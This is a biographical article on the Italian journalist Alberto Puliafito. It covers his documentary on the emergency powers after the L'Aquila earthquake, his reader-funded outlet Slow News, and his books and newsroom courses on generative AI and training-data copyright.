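# Alberto Puliafito: Italian journalist, documentary maker and director of Slow News

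## His career in outline and his film on the L'Aquila earthquake

Alberto Puliafito is an Italian journalist and documentary director. He co-founded and edits Slow News, an outlet for slow journalism, which gives up speed and volume for depth, verification and context. He also writes Artificiale, the artificial intelligence newsletter of the Italian weekly Internazionale. Much of the public record of his career consists of short biographies that he or his publishers supplied. One of these is a Journalismfund.eu profile, last updated in February 2025. *Alberto Puliafito* describes him as a director, journalist and digital consultant, and lists "emergencies and their exploitation" among his subjects. It also mentions a 2019 visitor programme for journalists in the United States and a 2024 teaching post in Colombia.

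Before Slow News he worked for Blogo, an Italian network of blogs. Articolo21's report on a talk he gave in Prato in September 2014 introduced him as the founder of TvBlog and as Blogo's *direttore responsabile*, the editor legally responsible for what a publication carries. The first Slow News newsletter went out on 21 January 2015, according to *Buon compleanno Slow news* (2025) in VareseNews, a local news site that had followed him from his Blogo days into his later work as a trainer. He published a book on slow journalism with Daniele Nalbone shortly before taking part in a debate covered by VareseNews' *Qual è il futuro del giornalismo?* (2019). By 2023 he had also written *In principio era ChatGPT* with the digital strategist Mafe De Baggis (VareseNews, 2023). That book is about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large collections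 of examples. In 2024 and 2025 he wrote about AI for The Fix, a publication on the media business. He still directed Slow News in November 2025, when VareseNews' *Dall'intelligenza artificiale al lavoro editoriale, a Materia si apre la seconda giornata* (2025) covered a class he gave on AI and newsletters.

Puliafito's films came earlier. Michele Barbero's degree thesis at the LUISS university in Rome, *L'emergenza e l'inerzia. Politica e politiche dopo il sisma aquilano* (2012), credits him with two documentaries about L'Aquila, both from the company IK Produzioni: *Yes we camp* (2009) and *Comando e controllo* ("Command and control", 2010). The second is an argument about how Italy governs disasters, and it is hard to understand without knowing the relevant law.

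### The earthquake and the emergency powers

The earthquake struck L'Aquila, the capital of the Abruzzo region, at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April 2009. It killed 308 people, injured more than 1,500 and forced about 67,000 from their homes. The Protezione Civile, the national civil protection department, which runs disaster response under the prime minister's office, was responsible for the relief effort. Its head, Guido Bertolaso, became commissioner for the emergency the same day. At the peak, 35,690 people were in tents and 31,769 in hotels, with 171 reception areas, according to the slides with which the Protezione Civile (2010) handed over to its successors on 29 January 2010.

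Bertolaso's authority came from a state of emergency, a formal declaration that lets the Italian government act by special orders outside ordinary law. Barbero sets out how it worked under law 225 of 1992, the rule in force at the time:

1. The Council of Ministers, on the prime minister's proposal, declares the emergency and fixes its duration and territory. The law reserved this for events that ordinary means could not handle: natural disasters, catastrophes and, in a phrase that caused trouble later, "other events".
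2. The government then issues orders that may depart from any law in force, so long as they respect the general principles of the legal system. Each order has to name the rules it sets aside. The prime minister can delegate the work to a commissioner.
3. The commissioner acts under those orders. At L'Aquila a decree of 28 April 2009 also told Bertolaso to build lasting homes urgently, on sites chosen outside the normal rules, and let contractors pass up to half of the work to other firms.
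4. Contracts can go out without a public tender. This step did not even need a special order, because the procurement code already allowed it in cases of extreme urgency. The homes in question were the C.A.S.E. housing, new earthquake-resistant blocks around L'Aquila for people who had lost their own, and the department negotiated directly for more than 560 million of roughly 788 million euros of that work.

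The powers had spread well beyond earthquakes, though few people would object to most of them in the week after one. A 2001 decree extended them to "great events", which needed no declared emergency, and a 2008 decree exempted the orders from prior review by the Court of Auditors, the state's financial watchdog. Blitz Quotidiano reported that one order dealt with celebrations for the fourth centenary of the birth of Saint Joseph of Cupertino. Barbero cites the jurist Andrea Cardone, who counted 10 orders in 1993, 38 in 1997 and an average of 103 a year between 2005 and 2010.

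The cost of these orders is much less certain. A text in the Italian parliament's records repeats an estimate of more than 6.5 billion euros for 330 orders between December 2001 and January 2006. Only 75 of those orders had public allocations, worth about 1.5 billion euros, and the estimate in effect applies their average cost to the other 255. The department disputed part of the estimate. According to Blitz Quotidiano, a later report by the public contracts authority put the department's spending at 13 billion euros over nine years.

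In the month after the handover, the legal scholar Alfredo Fioritto (2010) complained that nobody could say when an emergency had ended and that the prime minister decided matters that ordinary rules leave to administrators. Both complaints appear in Puliafito's film.

### *Comando e controllo*

The film's title, *Comando e controllo*, repeats the name of the department's coordinating office at L'Aquila, the Direzione di Comando e Controllo. Fulvio Nebbia produced the film. Filmelier's catalogue entry lists a running time of 70 minutes, and its synopsis refers to "disaster capitalism". According to Marina Melchionda's *Terremoto d'Abruzzo. Uno "Stato d'Emergenza" tutto italiano* (2010), the film had no distribution in Italy when it reached New York in April 2010.

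Melchionda describes a camera moving through the only one of some 170 camps that the department would open to journalists, who had to be accompanied by a guide. Puliafito said the department kept the others closed "for security reasons". Because the film shows only one camp, chosen by the department, its case about the others has to rest on testimony. Some of that testimony is grateful, with residents saying help reached them faster than it had reached survivors of earlier earthquakes in Umbria and Campania. One woman talks about how much it matters to have clean clothes in a drawer or supper on the stove, then asks the director to hide her face because she fears the authorities will not give her house back if she talks too much.

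The film's best detail is that nobody could cook in the camps and every meal arrived ready, as l'Unità reported in its review of 22 April 2010. An elderly woman recalls being given too much food. Another resident describes an immediate and excessive comfort that "almost narcotised us" and made people feel like guests. Puliafito told the paper that a year after the earthquake some displaced people still lived in a barracks where no one could cook. He infers that total assistance, however kind, stops people from taking charge of their own town again. Barbero's account of the camps is similar. He describes fences, a curfew, restricted entry for outsiders and a lack of wine, coffee and chocolate, and says many camps allowed no leafleting or assemblies. He accepts that security could justify some of this but considers the whole authoritarian.

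The film then moves from the camps to the chain of command. As l'Unità summarises it, mayors and local bodies normally handle emergencies, but at L'Aquila the government put the department in charge and gave it direct control of the contracts. Under the 1992 law, however, local authorities led only in smaller emergencies, and the national government was responsible for disasters on the scale of L'Aquila. Giuseppe Zamberletti, the former minister who inspired the modern Protezione Civile, also appears as a critic. His criticism is awkward for the government because he had held extraordinary powers himself as a commissioner and minister in earlier disasters. Barbero, another critic of the system, thinks that the earthquake fully justified a centralised rescue. He objects to what the government did with the same powers once the rescue was over, which is also the stronger half of Puliafito's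 objection.

The department built new housing. Puliafito told l'Unità that "the great game" had been to pass off construction from scratch as reconstruction. He argued that the C.A.S.E. blocks cost a great deal, broke up the social fabric, emptied the historic centre, housed only some of the displaced and served above all as propaganda. The department's own slides support his point about the wording, at least, since they present the new blocks and the temporary wooden houses together under the heading "light reconstruction". Writing three and a half years after the earthquake, Barbero found nearly all of the historic centre just as the tremors had left it.

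The criticism of the cost also has some merit. The slides list 777.7 million euros for the C.A.S.E. housing and 286.6 million for the wooden houses. That is roughly 52,000 euros for each of the about 15,000 people in the C.A.S.E. housing, and 34,000 for each of the 8,529 planned places in the wooden houses. The government would reply that people got a proper, earthquake-safe flat instead of a container, and many of them were glad of it. Barbero quotes an activist who recalls that residents at first greeted the flats as manna from heaven.

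The New School in New York showed the film on the first anniversary of the earthquake, 6 April 2010, at the invitation of the local circle of Italy's Democratic Party. Puliafito discussed it with Anna Di Lellio, who taught there, and the journalist Alexander Stille, who had written a book on Silvio Berlusconi. Stille and Puliafito agreed about L'Aquila but disagreed, more than Melchionda's report makes clear, about why Italian governments could resort to a state of emergency so easily. Stille blamed a weakened parliament and the government's monopoly of the main media. Puliafito did not want his film to be seen as another attack on Berlusconi, then prime minister. He said that Abruzzo was only the latest case and that earlier governments had used similar tools to get round parliament. Stille's explanation implied that a freer press would solve much of the problem, while Puliafito's implied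 that the law needed to change.

Cardone's figures partly support both of them. Puliafito was right that extraordinary commissioners were in use long before Berlusconi entered politics. Italian governments relied on them in the 1970s and 1980s, and the waste emergency in Campania dragged on for almost twenty years under one commissioner after another. But nobody had used them as much as Berlusconi, two of whose governments, those of 2001 to 2005 and of 2008 onwards, issued 590 of the 1,124 orders that Cardone counted between 1992 and July 2010.

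### How many people had a home

In February 2010 Bertolaso told the Senate that the department had built earthquake-resistant homes in 80 to 90 days, giving more than 18,000 people of L'Aquila the chance to move into a house. Melchionda compares this with the department's official data of 29 January, which showed 12,803 people in the C.A.S.E. housing and temporary wooden houses combined, over 5,000 fewer than Bertolaso's figure.

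Timing explains some of the gap, since the department was still handing over flats in January and expected to finish at the end of February. For early 2010 Barbero gives 14,669 people in the C.A.S.E. blocks and 1,609 in the wooden houses, a total of 16,278, which is closer to Bertolaso's figure but still below it. Bertolaso may have been counting the places the programme would offer when complete, rather than the people who had moved in. The finished blocks hold about 15,000 people, and the department planned wooden houses for another 2,800 within the municipality. Together that makes 17,800, close to the figure he gave the Senate, and his phrase "the chance to enter a house" is vague enough to include places that were not yet ready.

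Either way, the dispute concerns a minority of the displaced. In Barbero's breakdown, 27,288 people, just over half, had found their own lodging with a public allowance, and another 8,876 lived in hotels, barracks or flats rented at public expense. The announcement of the New York screening, i-Italy's *Comando e Controllo* (2010), erred in the other direction by saying that thousands were still confined to tents, when the department's January count showed no one in the tent camps.

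### The department's case, the books and the reforms

The handover slides contain a serious case for the department. Within 48 hours it had 10,927 people in the field and was assisting 27,772 residents. Its inspectors carried out 72,855 safety checks on buildings, and it opened 29 prefabricated schools. According to the slides, no strong earthquake since Messina in 1908 had had its epicentre in a large Italian city, and the 19 building sites were chosen to avoid creating one huge new town. Barbero quotes several observers who praise the rescue without reservation, including some who are hostile to the government.

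The slides also list 1.143 billion euros in contracts awarded, 286 tender procedures, no lawsuits lost and no objections from the Court of Auditors. The lack of objections means less than it seems to, because the 2008 decree had already exempted the emergency orders from the court's prior review.

Blitz Quotidiano quotes Bertolaso dismissing his critics' accusations as "only slanders". He said the department handled a billion euros a year, of which 850 million went on loans from past emergencies and 150 million on staff, forest fires and forecasting. That is a routine budget. The C.A.S.E. housing alone cost almost 778 million euros in under a year, so the money for L'Aquila must have been additional, and the critics meant money of this kind.

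The sharpest dispute was over a plan to create a company for the department. A decree of 30 December 2009 set up Protezione civile servizi, a joint-stock company that the prime minister's office would own outright and the Court of Auditors would check only after the event. Bertolaso said it would cut through bureaucracy. In a later interview summarised by Blitz Quotidiano, he added that the law would have kept contractors from taking disputes over works for the 2009 G8 summit to arbitration, a system he compared to a feeding trough. Parliament removed the company from the decree when it converted it into law on 26 February 2010, as a judicial scandal broke over the department and its major events. Five weeks later, the New York announcement still described the film as showing how the government had turned the agency into a company, although the plan had already failed.

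Puliafito named his book after it. To report *Protezione civile spa*, published by Aliberti in 2010, he pitched a tent at L'Aquila and stayed for several weeks. Barbero singles the book out among the well-documented investigations of the camps and uses it as a source, but he finds its style too polemical and its author prejudiced. He adds that his own interviews confirmed the worrying things it described. The people he names for this include a member of a residents' committee and L'Aquila's mayor, Massimo Cialente, who fought the emergency administration for years, so their confirmation supports the book's account but is not neutral.

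In December 2010 Puliafito wrote about the Italian Red Cross in Il Fatto Quotidiano, in an article titled *Croce rossa al verde e imbavagliata* (roughly "Red Cross broke and gagged"). As in his work on L'Aquila, his subjects were extraordinary administration and people being kept from speaking. He reported that the organisation, which four ministries supervised and a government commissioner ran, had a negative cash balance of 50.6 million euros. Three weeks before the article, the commissioner had approved a code of ethics that barred members from giving interviews.

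The law did change, though not smoothly. In February 2011 parliament passed a first attempt, which made emergency orders subject to the economy ministry's agreement and to prior review by the Court of Auditors. Franco Gabrielli, Bertolaso's successor, protested that it would sink the Protezione Civile "like the Titanic", and Blitz Quotidiano reported him repeating the complaint a year later. His objection was fair, because such a body is meant to act quickly.

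Two decrees of 2012 further limited the scope of the emergency powers and tried to restore some of their speed. The first ended the department's role in events that involved no declared emergency. The second, of 15 May, deleted "other events" from the 1992 law and normally limited a state of emergency to 90 days, with one extension of 60. It also listed the purposes an order could serve, required the government to name at the outset the ordinary authority that would take over, and moved the power to issue orders from the prime minister to the head of the department. These rules match Puliafito's criticisms of the emergency powers fairly closely, but Barbero attributes the change of mood to the scandals of early 2010 and does not suggest that the film or the book contributed to it.

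The new limits were also flexible, since they apply "as a rule". They were first tested within days, when earthquakes hit Emilia on 20 and 29 May 2012. The government declared a 60-day emergency, then extended it by decree into 2013.

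## Slow News: the outlet, the book and the documentary

After L'Aquila, Puliafito's main subject became journalism itself. He and a few colleagues founded Slow News in 2014 and turned it into a small Milan-based company in 2017, according to the profile *Slow News* on the website of Journalismfund.eu, which funds investigative reporting. They publish long articles, investigations and series on technology, the environment and poverty, and on "radical proposals" such as a universal basic income. They do not claim to be neutral. On the outlet's website, which VareseNews quoted on its tenth birthday, the team describes journalism as "also a political activity, in its highest sense".

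Slow News has no daily news or advertising. Puliafito explained why it dropped daily news in Steady's *Slow News*, an interview after the first Covid lockdown with the company that handled the outlet's memberships. He argued that a piece of news is new only until the next one arrives, and then people forget it. The team focused on series about a few chosen subjects. Slow News also made Slow News Talk, a podcast of long conversations hosted by Puliafito, and later Slowly, a weekly podcast on one subject at a time.

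### Who killed journalism?

In *Slow journalism. Chi ha ucciso il giornalismo?* ("Who killed journalism?", 2019), Puliafito and the journalist Daniele Nalbone explain his reason for dropping advertising. He also discussed it several times that year with VareseNews. The paper runs a journalism festival where he speaks, and it let him make his case without much challenge.

Sites that are free to read and live on advertising depend on clicks for their income. In *Il futuro del giornalismo?*, a May 2019 VareseNews interview, Puliafito recalled that when he began working online, clicks were the only goal his publisher set. When your salary comes from clicks, he said, you soon learn all the tricks. One of the simplest is to publish more, because each extra article is another chance of a click, as long as it costs almost nothing to produce. He remembered people earning 3 to 5 euros an article. At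 that rate, a writer needs between 200 and 333 articles a month to make 1,000 euros, or roughly seven to eleven every day. Nobody can check much at that speed, and Puliafito concluded that this was no longer really journalism.

Puliafito calls the result a commodity, a product that is the same whoever makes it. VareseNews' *Come ti "intorto" con un clic* (2019) applies the word to a story that every outlet passes on in the same form, without investigating it. Readers have little reason to pay for such a story or to care which site they read it on, so the publisher falls back on advertising and the cycle starts again. Meanwhile, the advertisers are leaving. Puliafito pointed out that they have no particular interest in good journalism and can now promote themselves on social networks.

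If advertisers moved their money to social networks, fees would have fallen even at a newspaper that never counted clicks. It is unclear from his 2019 interviews how much of the damage came from the pursuit of clicks and how much from the loss of advertising. The difference matters because giving up advertising deals with the first problem but does not replace the money lost to the second.

His solution was for readers to pay. In the May interview he described a slow journalism free of advertising and the obsession with clicks, and admitted, "I know, it's a utopia." He still thought it worth aiming for, to reach at least something in between. Some newspapers already had such compromises. In November 2019 VareseNews mentioned the Guardian, which kept its website free, asked readers for subscriptions or donations, and had made a profit the previous year. Several German papers gave away many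 articles and charged for the longer ones.

At the November debate, Puliafito called the idea that print needs defending "nonsense" and said that if anyone caught him defending the smartphone in twenty years' time, they should have him committed. Although he directed *Comando e controllo*, which is watchdog journalism throughout, he also complained that the fashion for journalism as a watchdog on power had left many people thinking that newspapers should report only what goes wrong. He said journalists should cover what works too, and gave the long fall in extreme poverty as an example.

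### Paying for Slow News

Puliafito told Steady that Slow News had relied on members from the start, and in May 2019 he announced that it would soon test a "pay what you can" system. He objected to paywalls because they make access to journalism depend on wealth, and he hoped that better-off readers would choose to give more. By January 2025, everything Slow News published was free to read and reuse.

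Besides paying, some members helped research series as sources, advisers, fact-checkers or guides. The team called them "consu-readers", a blend of "consultant" and "reader". A nurse who reads a draft about hospitals can catch mistakes that an editor might miss. But a member who funds a series, appears in it as a source and checks its facts has a lot of influence over it, and Puliafito did not explain to Steady how the team handled that.

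The income did not cover the team's living costs, so at least in the early years the founders' other work subsidised the outlet along with its readers. When he spoke to Steady, they were all keeping their other freelance jobs until Slow News broke even, a point he said was getting "closer and closer". Steady published the interview among its customer success stories, so an optimistic forecast was to be expected. He was less optimistic in his anniversary post of January 2025, writing that they had paid people well but had also run up against "the harsh reality" of a few people doing everything.

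### The documentary

*Slow News* is also the title of a 93-minute documentary that Puliafito directed, wrote with Andrea Coccia and Fulvio Nebbia, and spent five years on. Nebbia produced, shot and edited it. Cineuropa's *Slow News* gives the story. Four independent journalists in Milan meet Peter Laufer, a professor at the University of Oregon who wrote a Slow News manifesto modelled on Slow Food, the Italian movement against fast food. They then set out to connect journalists in other countries who have had the same idea without knowing one another. Among them are:

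- Rob Orchard of Delayed Gratification, a British quarterly, printed on paper, that boasts of being the last to reach a story and goes back to events once the dust has settled;
- the team of De Correspondent, a Dutch site that lives on its members;
- Lea Korsgaard of Zetland in Denmark.

Slow Food's motto is that food should be "good, clean and fair". In *The contagion of slow journalism*, an interview with Laufer, Ruggiero reports how the scholar Harold Gess applied these three words to journalism. Good journalism is carefully researched and matters to a particular community. Clean journalism avoids stereotypes and does not exploit the people it covers. Fair journalism is accessible to everyone and gives the people who make it decent working conditions. It may also take sides. Puliafito's complaints about 3-euro articles and paywalls fall under "fair", as does his outlet's openness about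 its politics.

The filmmakers and their sales agent changed how they presented the film over the years. The 2017 pitch, published by the audiovisual market MIA, blamed a "click-based model of business" and named the stand-up comedian Giorgio Montanini as the planned narrator. By 2020 the cast list no longer included Montanini and the synopsis no longer mentioned the business model. Film Commission Torino Piemonte, which supported the film's development in 2016 and its production in 2018, describes it as being about information "in the age of fake news, post-truth and populism". The film's page on the website of its sales agent, Java Films, opens with the word "infodemic". Each version reflected the worries of its time, although the film is about ignoring the news cycle. This also made the film sound less original, because by 2020 many people were worrying about fake news and far fewer were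 asking what a website pays for an article.

The interviewees include the economist Julia Cagé and Giovanni De Mauro, the editor of Internazionale, the weekly for which Puliafito would later write Artificiale. *Slow News* had its world premiere at the 22nd Thessaloniki Documentary Festival in 2020, where it was shown online because of the pandemic. It went on to festivals in Berlin, Paris and Spain, and won the audience award for best documentary at Italy's Glocal Film Festival in 2021. The film has an international sales agent and a 52-minute version.

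The synopsis ends with the question of whether all these people will build something new together. In Italy, at least, they did not. Puliafito had wanted the country's independent outlets to form a federation and share costs instead of competing, but in his anniversary post he wrote that this had "remained a dream". He wrote that some collaborations had gone very well, while others had failed because of "egos and brands and logos".

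### Who slow journalism reaches

Ruggiero objected to Laufer that slow journalism may be luxury journalism. Television and the phone brought news to people who had no time for a newspaper, and a long article in a members' magazine could leave them behind again. Laufer replied that an information elite already exists and that slow news need not be difficult to read. He was not sure journalists would succeed in getting people with a superficial interest in the news to spend more time on it. Slow News has gone further than most by making everything free, but readers still need time, which may well be a bigger barrier than price.

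Free content also weakens the reason to pay. Readers of Slow News give money out of goodwill, and few Italians seem willing to do that. IRPIMedia, an Italian investigative site, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that it had some 190 members and that its membership scheme cost more than it brought in. If each member gave 100 euros, the total of 19,000 euros would not be enough to employ one reporter for a year. But IRPIMedia found that membership rose when its journalists presented their work in person, so part of the problem may be that few people have heard of such outlets.

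Paying readers also put pressure on a publication. Giovanni Tateo, editorial director of the reader-funded magazine menelique, told VareseNews in 2021 that readers pay to guarantee the magazine's independence and then complain more sharply, sending emails to ask why it has not covered particular topics. This is still better than the pressure to meet a click target, because at least it concerns the journalism.

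The outlets that Puliafito held up as models have had mixed fortunes. At the November 2019 debate he praised The Correspondent, the new English-language offshoot of De Correspondent, which suggested a fee of 100 euros but let members pay what they liked. The English-language site closed at the start of 2021. When Ruggiero spoke to Laufer, Delayed Gratification, De Correspondent and Zetland were all still publishing, and Laufer called Delayed Gratification small but successful as a business. But Ruggiero could not think of a comparable outlet founded in the previous few years, and wondered whether the niche was already full. Laufer answered that it was better to look at slow journalism's influence on the rest of the press than to count titles. Influence is a reasonable thing to hope for, but it is very hard to measure and does not itself bring in money. Laufer granted that some outlets do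 good work, run out of money and disappear.

It is also unclear whether slow news makes readers feel any better. Ruggiero cited research on Zetland's users which found more stress among them, because they added slow news to the fast news they were already reading. Laufer advised deciding how much news one needs and stopping there. He had once avoided all news for six days and caught up on the seventh, which he found "quite stressful". He also described standing at a window in Rome, trying not to check his phone for a California election result he wanted to know "right away", and then giving in. Some news is useful because it is quick, so Puliafito's remark to Steady that "classic news" is not useful goes too far. Delayed Gratification can wait to cover events because other reporters cover them as they happen.

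### The investigations

The better argument for Slow News is its reporting. Journalismfund.eu lists cities, surveillance and poverty among Puliafito's subjects, and several of the outlet's projects combine these with coverage of public spending.

The largest was A Brave New Europe, which Slow News made with Secondo Welfare, a research group on social policy. Between September 2021 and July 2022 they published ten articles and then a video on the European Union's cohesion policy, which sends money to poorer regions. The articles covered topics such as housing, educational poverty and urban regeneration. OpenCoesione, the Italian government's open-data portal on this spending, was then tracking more than 1.7 million projects. It supported the editors, served as one of their main sources and gave them an interview for the video. This arrangement suited a series meant to explain the policy to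 people who had never heard of it, but it would have been too close for a series meant to criticise the policy.

Puliafito did turn to criticism in Smart Controlled, an investigation he and his collaborators made into Venice's Smart Control Room, the city's monitoring centre. Alemagna recommended the first episode in a mailing-list post, *Venezia, contributo di accesso e Smart Control Room*. The episode covers the access fee that Venice introduced on 25 April 2024 and whether anyone can track a person through a phone's location data. Cohesion money had helped to pay for the control room. The synopsis points out that the EU means this money to reduce inequality, and raises the question of whether a surveillance centre does so for the people who live in Venice. Puliafito had asked a similar question at L'Aquila about money for people who had lost their homes.

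The clearest result came from Portoscuso, an industrial town in Sardinia. According to Secondo Welfare's *Rassegna Stampa*, heavy metals beneath the plants there exceed the legal limits thousands of times over, and the data became public after ten years only because Slow News asked for them. Secondo Welfare had been Slow News's partner, so it is not a neutral judge of its work. Even so, the story is the opposite of a commodity, because no other outlet could pass it on until someone had spent the time to get the figures.

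Slow News was still holding public events in November 2025, when VareseNews covered a series of Slow News days at its festival. The Slowly podcast has been less active. Reletter's *Slowly*, an entry in a newsletter directory, shows a gap of seven months since the last issue. In that issue, the team asked for subscriptions and wrote that Slow News "exists and resists" after ten years without advertising. Puliafito's personal newsletter came out more often. Reletter's *The Slow Journalist* lists 589 issues in about three years, or three to four a week, though the count may include an older archive. In May 2026 he used the newsletter to advertise a free webinar on making videos with AI.

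## How he came to write and teach about generative AI

Puliafito came to AI as someone who tries new tools and then teaches others to use them. In *Intelligenza artificiale* (2024), an anthology he introduced, he calls himself an early adopter who experiments with new technologies, studies them and takes them apart. His biography there mentions a background in biomedical engineering. Alongside Slow News, he consults on "digital transformation and monetisation" with Supercerchio, an independent studio, according to his author's note in The Fix.

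His teaching already covered online search. In a guide to environmental journalism he wrote for The Fix at the start of 2023, he tells reporters to add "filetype:xls" to a Google search to find spreadsheets they can download and examine. He also shows them Dataset Search, Google's search engine for data, where they can filter results by format or date and see which scholarly articles cite a dataset. In May 2024 he wrote another piece for The Fix, about using generative AI for advanced online search, and that autumn he included a lesson on research in an AI course.

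In 2019 he visited the United States through the IVLP, the State Department's exchange programme. Journalismfund.eu gives the theme as "responsible journalism". He was a Cátedra Europa professor in Colombia. By 2024 he had also taught generative AI to children in a primary school.

He explained why he wrote about the subject in VareseNews' *Conosciamo i rischi dell'AI. Concentriamoci su come possiamo usare questa tecnologia* (2023), an interview before a festival panel with his co-author Mafe De Baggis and the head of Google's News Lab. He said he and De Baggis were "super worried" that a wholly critical approach would distract people from the real problems and the opportunities. He was most concerned about access. Some people lack a device, a fast connection or the skill to use the software, and only a few companies can develop it, so he expected generative AI to multiply existing inequalities.

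He often tells the story of a father who could not find the words to write to a headteacher about his son being bullied. ChatGPT drafted the email, and the father got a meeting. The story is second-hand and one case proves little, but it explains why he thinks journalists judge these tools too narrowly. People who write for a living see a competitor, but the father used ChatGPT as people who could not write once used letter-writers.

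His other reason was that Italian journalism had misjudged the internet 25 years earlier, and he was "100%" sure it was making the same mistake with AI. As a consultant and trainer, he also has a commercial interest in newsrooms taking AI seriously.

### The books

Puliafito and De Baggis published *In principio era ChatGPT* ("In the beginning was ChatGPT") with Apogeo in 2023. In the introduction, which Apogeo put online, they describe themselves as an odd couple, a journalist and an advertising professional, and say they left their different styles as they were.

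De Baggis wrote the first chapter, a history of AI that begins with the invention of writing. Puliafito wrote the second, on large language models, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models on text to predict and produce language. In the preface, Stefano Gatti describes how engineers stopped trying to solve problems from the top down with fixed rules and instead gave software huge numbers of examples. They had already used this method to catch spam and to choose which customers should get an offer. Applying it to human writing and speech let them simulate how people express themselves without a good understanding of how the mind works.

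Gatti thinks this refutes the idea of the "stochastic parrot", a critics' phrase for a program that strings words together by probability without grasping their meaning. The two authors are more careful, writing that AI systems do not understand, at least not as humans do, but can still correct errors and solve reasoning problems. Following the computer scientist Nello Cristianini, they call these systems "alien" and warn readers not to expect envy, fear or self-awareness from them.

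They are less careful about learning, which they attribute to the machines along with kindness and the ability to recognise mistakes. They open with a remark by the essayist Nassim Taleb that GPT-4 learns and corrects its own nonsense. GPT-4 could revise an answer when a user pointed out an error, but the conversation did not retrain the model, so the next person to ask could get the same error.

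The third chapter covers the sources of machine learning and the value of the public domain, and the fourth covers regulation and transparency. The last two cover practical uses and the future. The authors promised to keep updating these two in digital form, which was sensible because the software changed every few months.

They also compiled a glossary that gives each term a technical definition and a practical example or metaphor. They drew on their own knowledge, the literature and many hours of using the software, and had AI systems help with the writing. They invite readers to guess which parts a machine helped to generate and bet that it will not be easy. The challenge makes their point about the quality of the text, but a glossary is an odd place for it, because the readers who need one are the least able to spot a wrong definition.

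*Intelligenza artificiale* followed in September 2024, published by BUR. It contains ten articles that Internazionale had selected from publications such as Wired, the New York Times and Aeon. Two of the weekly's editors, Daniele Cassandro and Pierfrancesco Romano, worked on the volume. Puliafito's introduction starts with a girl at the primary school asking why we don't call a calculator artificial intelligence. He thinks the only sensible answer is that nobody had invented the term when calculators appeared.

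He recommends the plural, "artificial intelligences", because it makes the machines seem less human and reminds people that large companies develop and sell them. His emphasis has changed noticeably since the 2023 book and its kindly machines. He now dwells on the energy and water that AI consumes, the underpaid labour behind it and the few private firms that control it. He still expects good uses in learning, research and public health, and hopes that AI can take over pointless work. He writes that the jobs AI is least able to replace, those involving care and human relationships, are also among the worst paid.

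### The argument over training data

The most contentious claim of *In principio era ChatGPT* is that people should not withhold their work from AI. Puliafito and De Baggis predict that generative AI will be built into word processors, databases, spreadsheets and software for images, music and video, so everyone will have to live with the quality of what it produces. That quality depends on the texts, images and other works used to train the models. If the most gifted and sensitive people keep their work out, they leave their "place at the table" to people with bad intentions and to producers of platitudes and prejudice. Puliafito and De Baggis conclude that authors should fight to get the best and most varied work into training.

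They compare a refusal to an author not wanting a text in an anthology, or a researcher not wanting a discovery in a paper. They add that artists and scholars made the same mistake thirty years ago, when they dismissed digital media as silly and left the conversation to others.

The premise is reasonable, since a model picks up the faults of its training data. The anthology comparison is much weaker. An author agrees to appear in an anthology, is credited by name and is often paid, and readers who like the piece can look for more. Someone using a chatbot rarely learns whose writing helped shape the answer.

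An individual author also has little reason to do what would be good for everyone. A single novel makes almost no difference to a model trained on a large part of the web, so a novelist who gives one away makes a sacrifice for a benefit that nobody will notice. The argument therefore suits a collective arrangement, such as a shared licence or a public collection of texts, better than it suits individual authors, whom the book accuses of protecting their "little garden". It is also a weak argument against payment, because a company that buys a licence gets the good writing too. Puliafito and De Baggis object to a debate *only* about protection and payment, which leaves room for paid licences.

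The harder problem is who benefits. Puliafito wrote in 2024 that a few companies control AI. If so, authors who share their work are giving it to those companies, and the public gets the improved product on the companies' terms. In the VareseNews interview, he proposed developing the technology openly and teaching it in state schools. The case for sharing would be much stronger if that happened.

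Puliafito set out the publishers' side himself in a lesson of his *AI course* (2024) on crawlers, the programs that visit websites and collect their content. A publisher can place a text file called robots.txt on its server, naming particular crawlers and the parts of the site they should not visit. The New York Times, for example, uses it to turn away the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Facebook. Puliafito cites a count by Ben Welsh of 1,158 news publishers in November 2024:

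| Crawler | Publishers opting out | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 594 | 51.3% |
| Common Crawl | 550 | 47.5% |
| Google AI | 510 | 44.0% |

So more than half refused OpenAI, but not the other two.

Puliafito writes that most people in journalism believe using their work without permission breaks copyright law and devalues the original. He illustrates the dispute with music. The Recording Industry Association of America accused AI companies of taking the value out of an artist's lifetime of work and selling the result in competition with the originals. Suno, an AI music company, admitted using copyrighted recordings but pleaded fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses without permission. Its rival Udio argued that it had only analysed recordings to find the patterns of musical styles, so that people could make new works. Puliafito left the legal question to the American judges.

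He had practical doubts about blocking. A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore, and its legal force was unsettled. No publisher can stop a reader from pasting an article into a chatbot. A site that blocks Perplexity, an AI search engine that lists its sources, disappears from those lists and may still have its archive copied. He conceded that blocking can give publishers leverage for payment, but said the money tends to go to the biggest ones, leaving little for small independent publishers.

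His last doubt was whether journalists should take money from technology companies again, knowing it would eventually stop. That is a good reason not to depend on the money, but not to refuse it. His position is also easier to hold at Slow News, which is free to read, than at a newspaper that could lose a subscriber whenever a chatbot's summary is good enough.

Others share his worry about a closed web. MIT Media Lab's *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* warns that the backlash against AI companies could put much of the web behind logins, paywalls and tolls, which would also hurt the academics and journalists who use crawlers for investigations. This supports the book's case for openness but doesn't address who should pay for training.

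Publishers now have better tools than the ones he described. By August 2026 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, let customers on all its plans set rules for individual crawlers, track which ones obeyed robots.txt and enforce the rules on those that did not. It also offered a way to charge for each crawl. This partly answers his objection about small publishers, who no longer need a lawyer and a negotiating team to name a price, but an AI company can still decline to pay it.

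Authors can also share their work on conditions. Santangelo, Sissa and Borghi (2025) chose a Creative Commons licence for *Critica di Chatgpt* that lets anyone copy and adapt the book with credit, provided the use is not commercial and adaptations carry the same licence. The anthology comparison leaves out that an author can want as many readers as possible and still object to a company selling the result.

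### The course for The Fix

The crawler lesson was part of a free email course that Puliafito wrote for editors and other newsroom leaders. According to The Fix's *AI for journalists and newsrooms* (2024), the course began on 26 September 2024 and had eight weekly instalments. Its topics included the basics of AI, how to report on it, and its use in research, fact-checking, search engine optimisation and social media.

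The research lesson in The Fix's *AI course* (2024) presents AI as a tool for finding stories, analysing large datasets and making research faster and more accurate. The emphasis on speed is slightly surprising from the director of Slow News, as is a course covering search engine optimisation (SEO) and social media, skills that websites relied on for clicks. A year earlier, he had told VareseNews that he feared people would treat AI as the solution to everything, as they had once treated SEO and social media.

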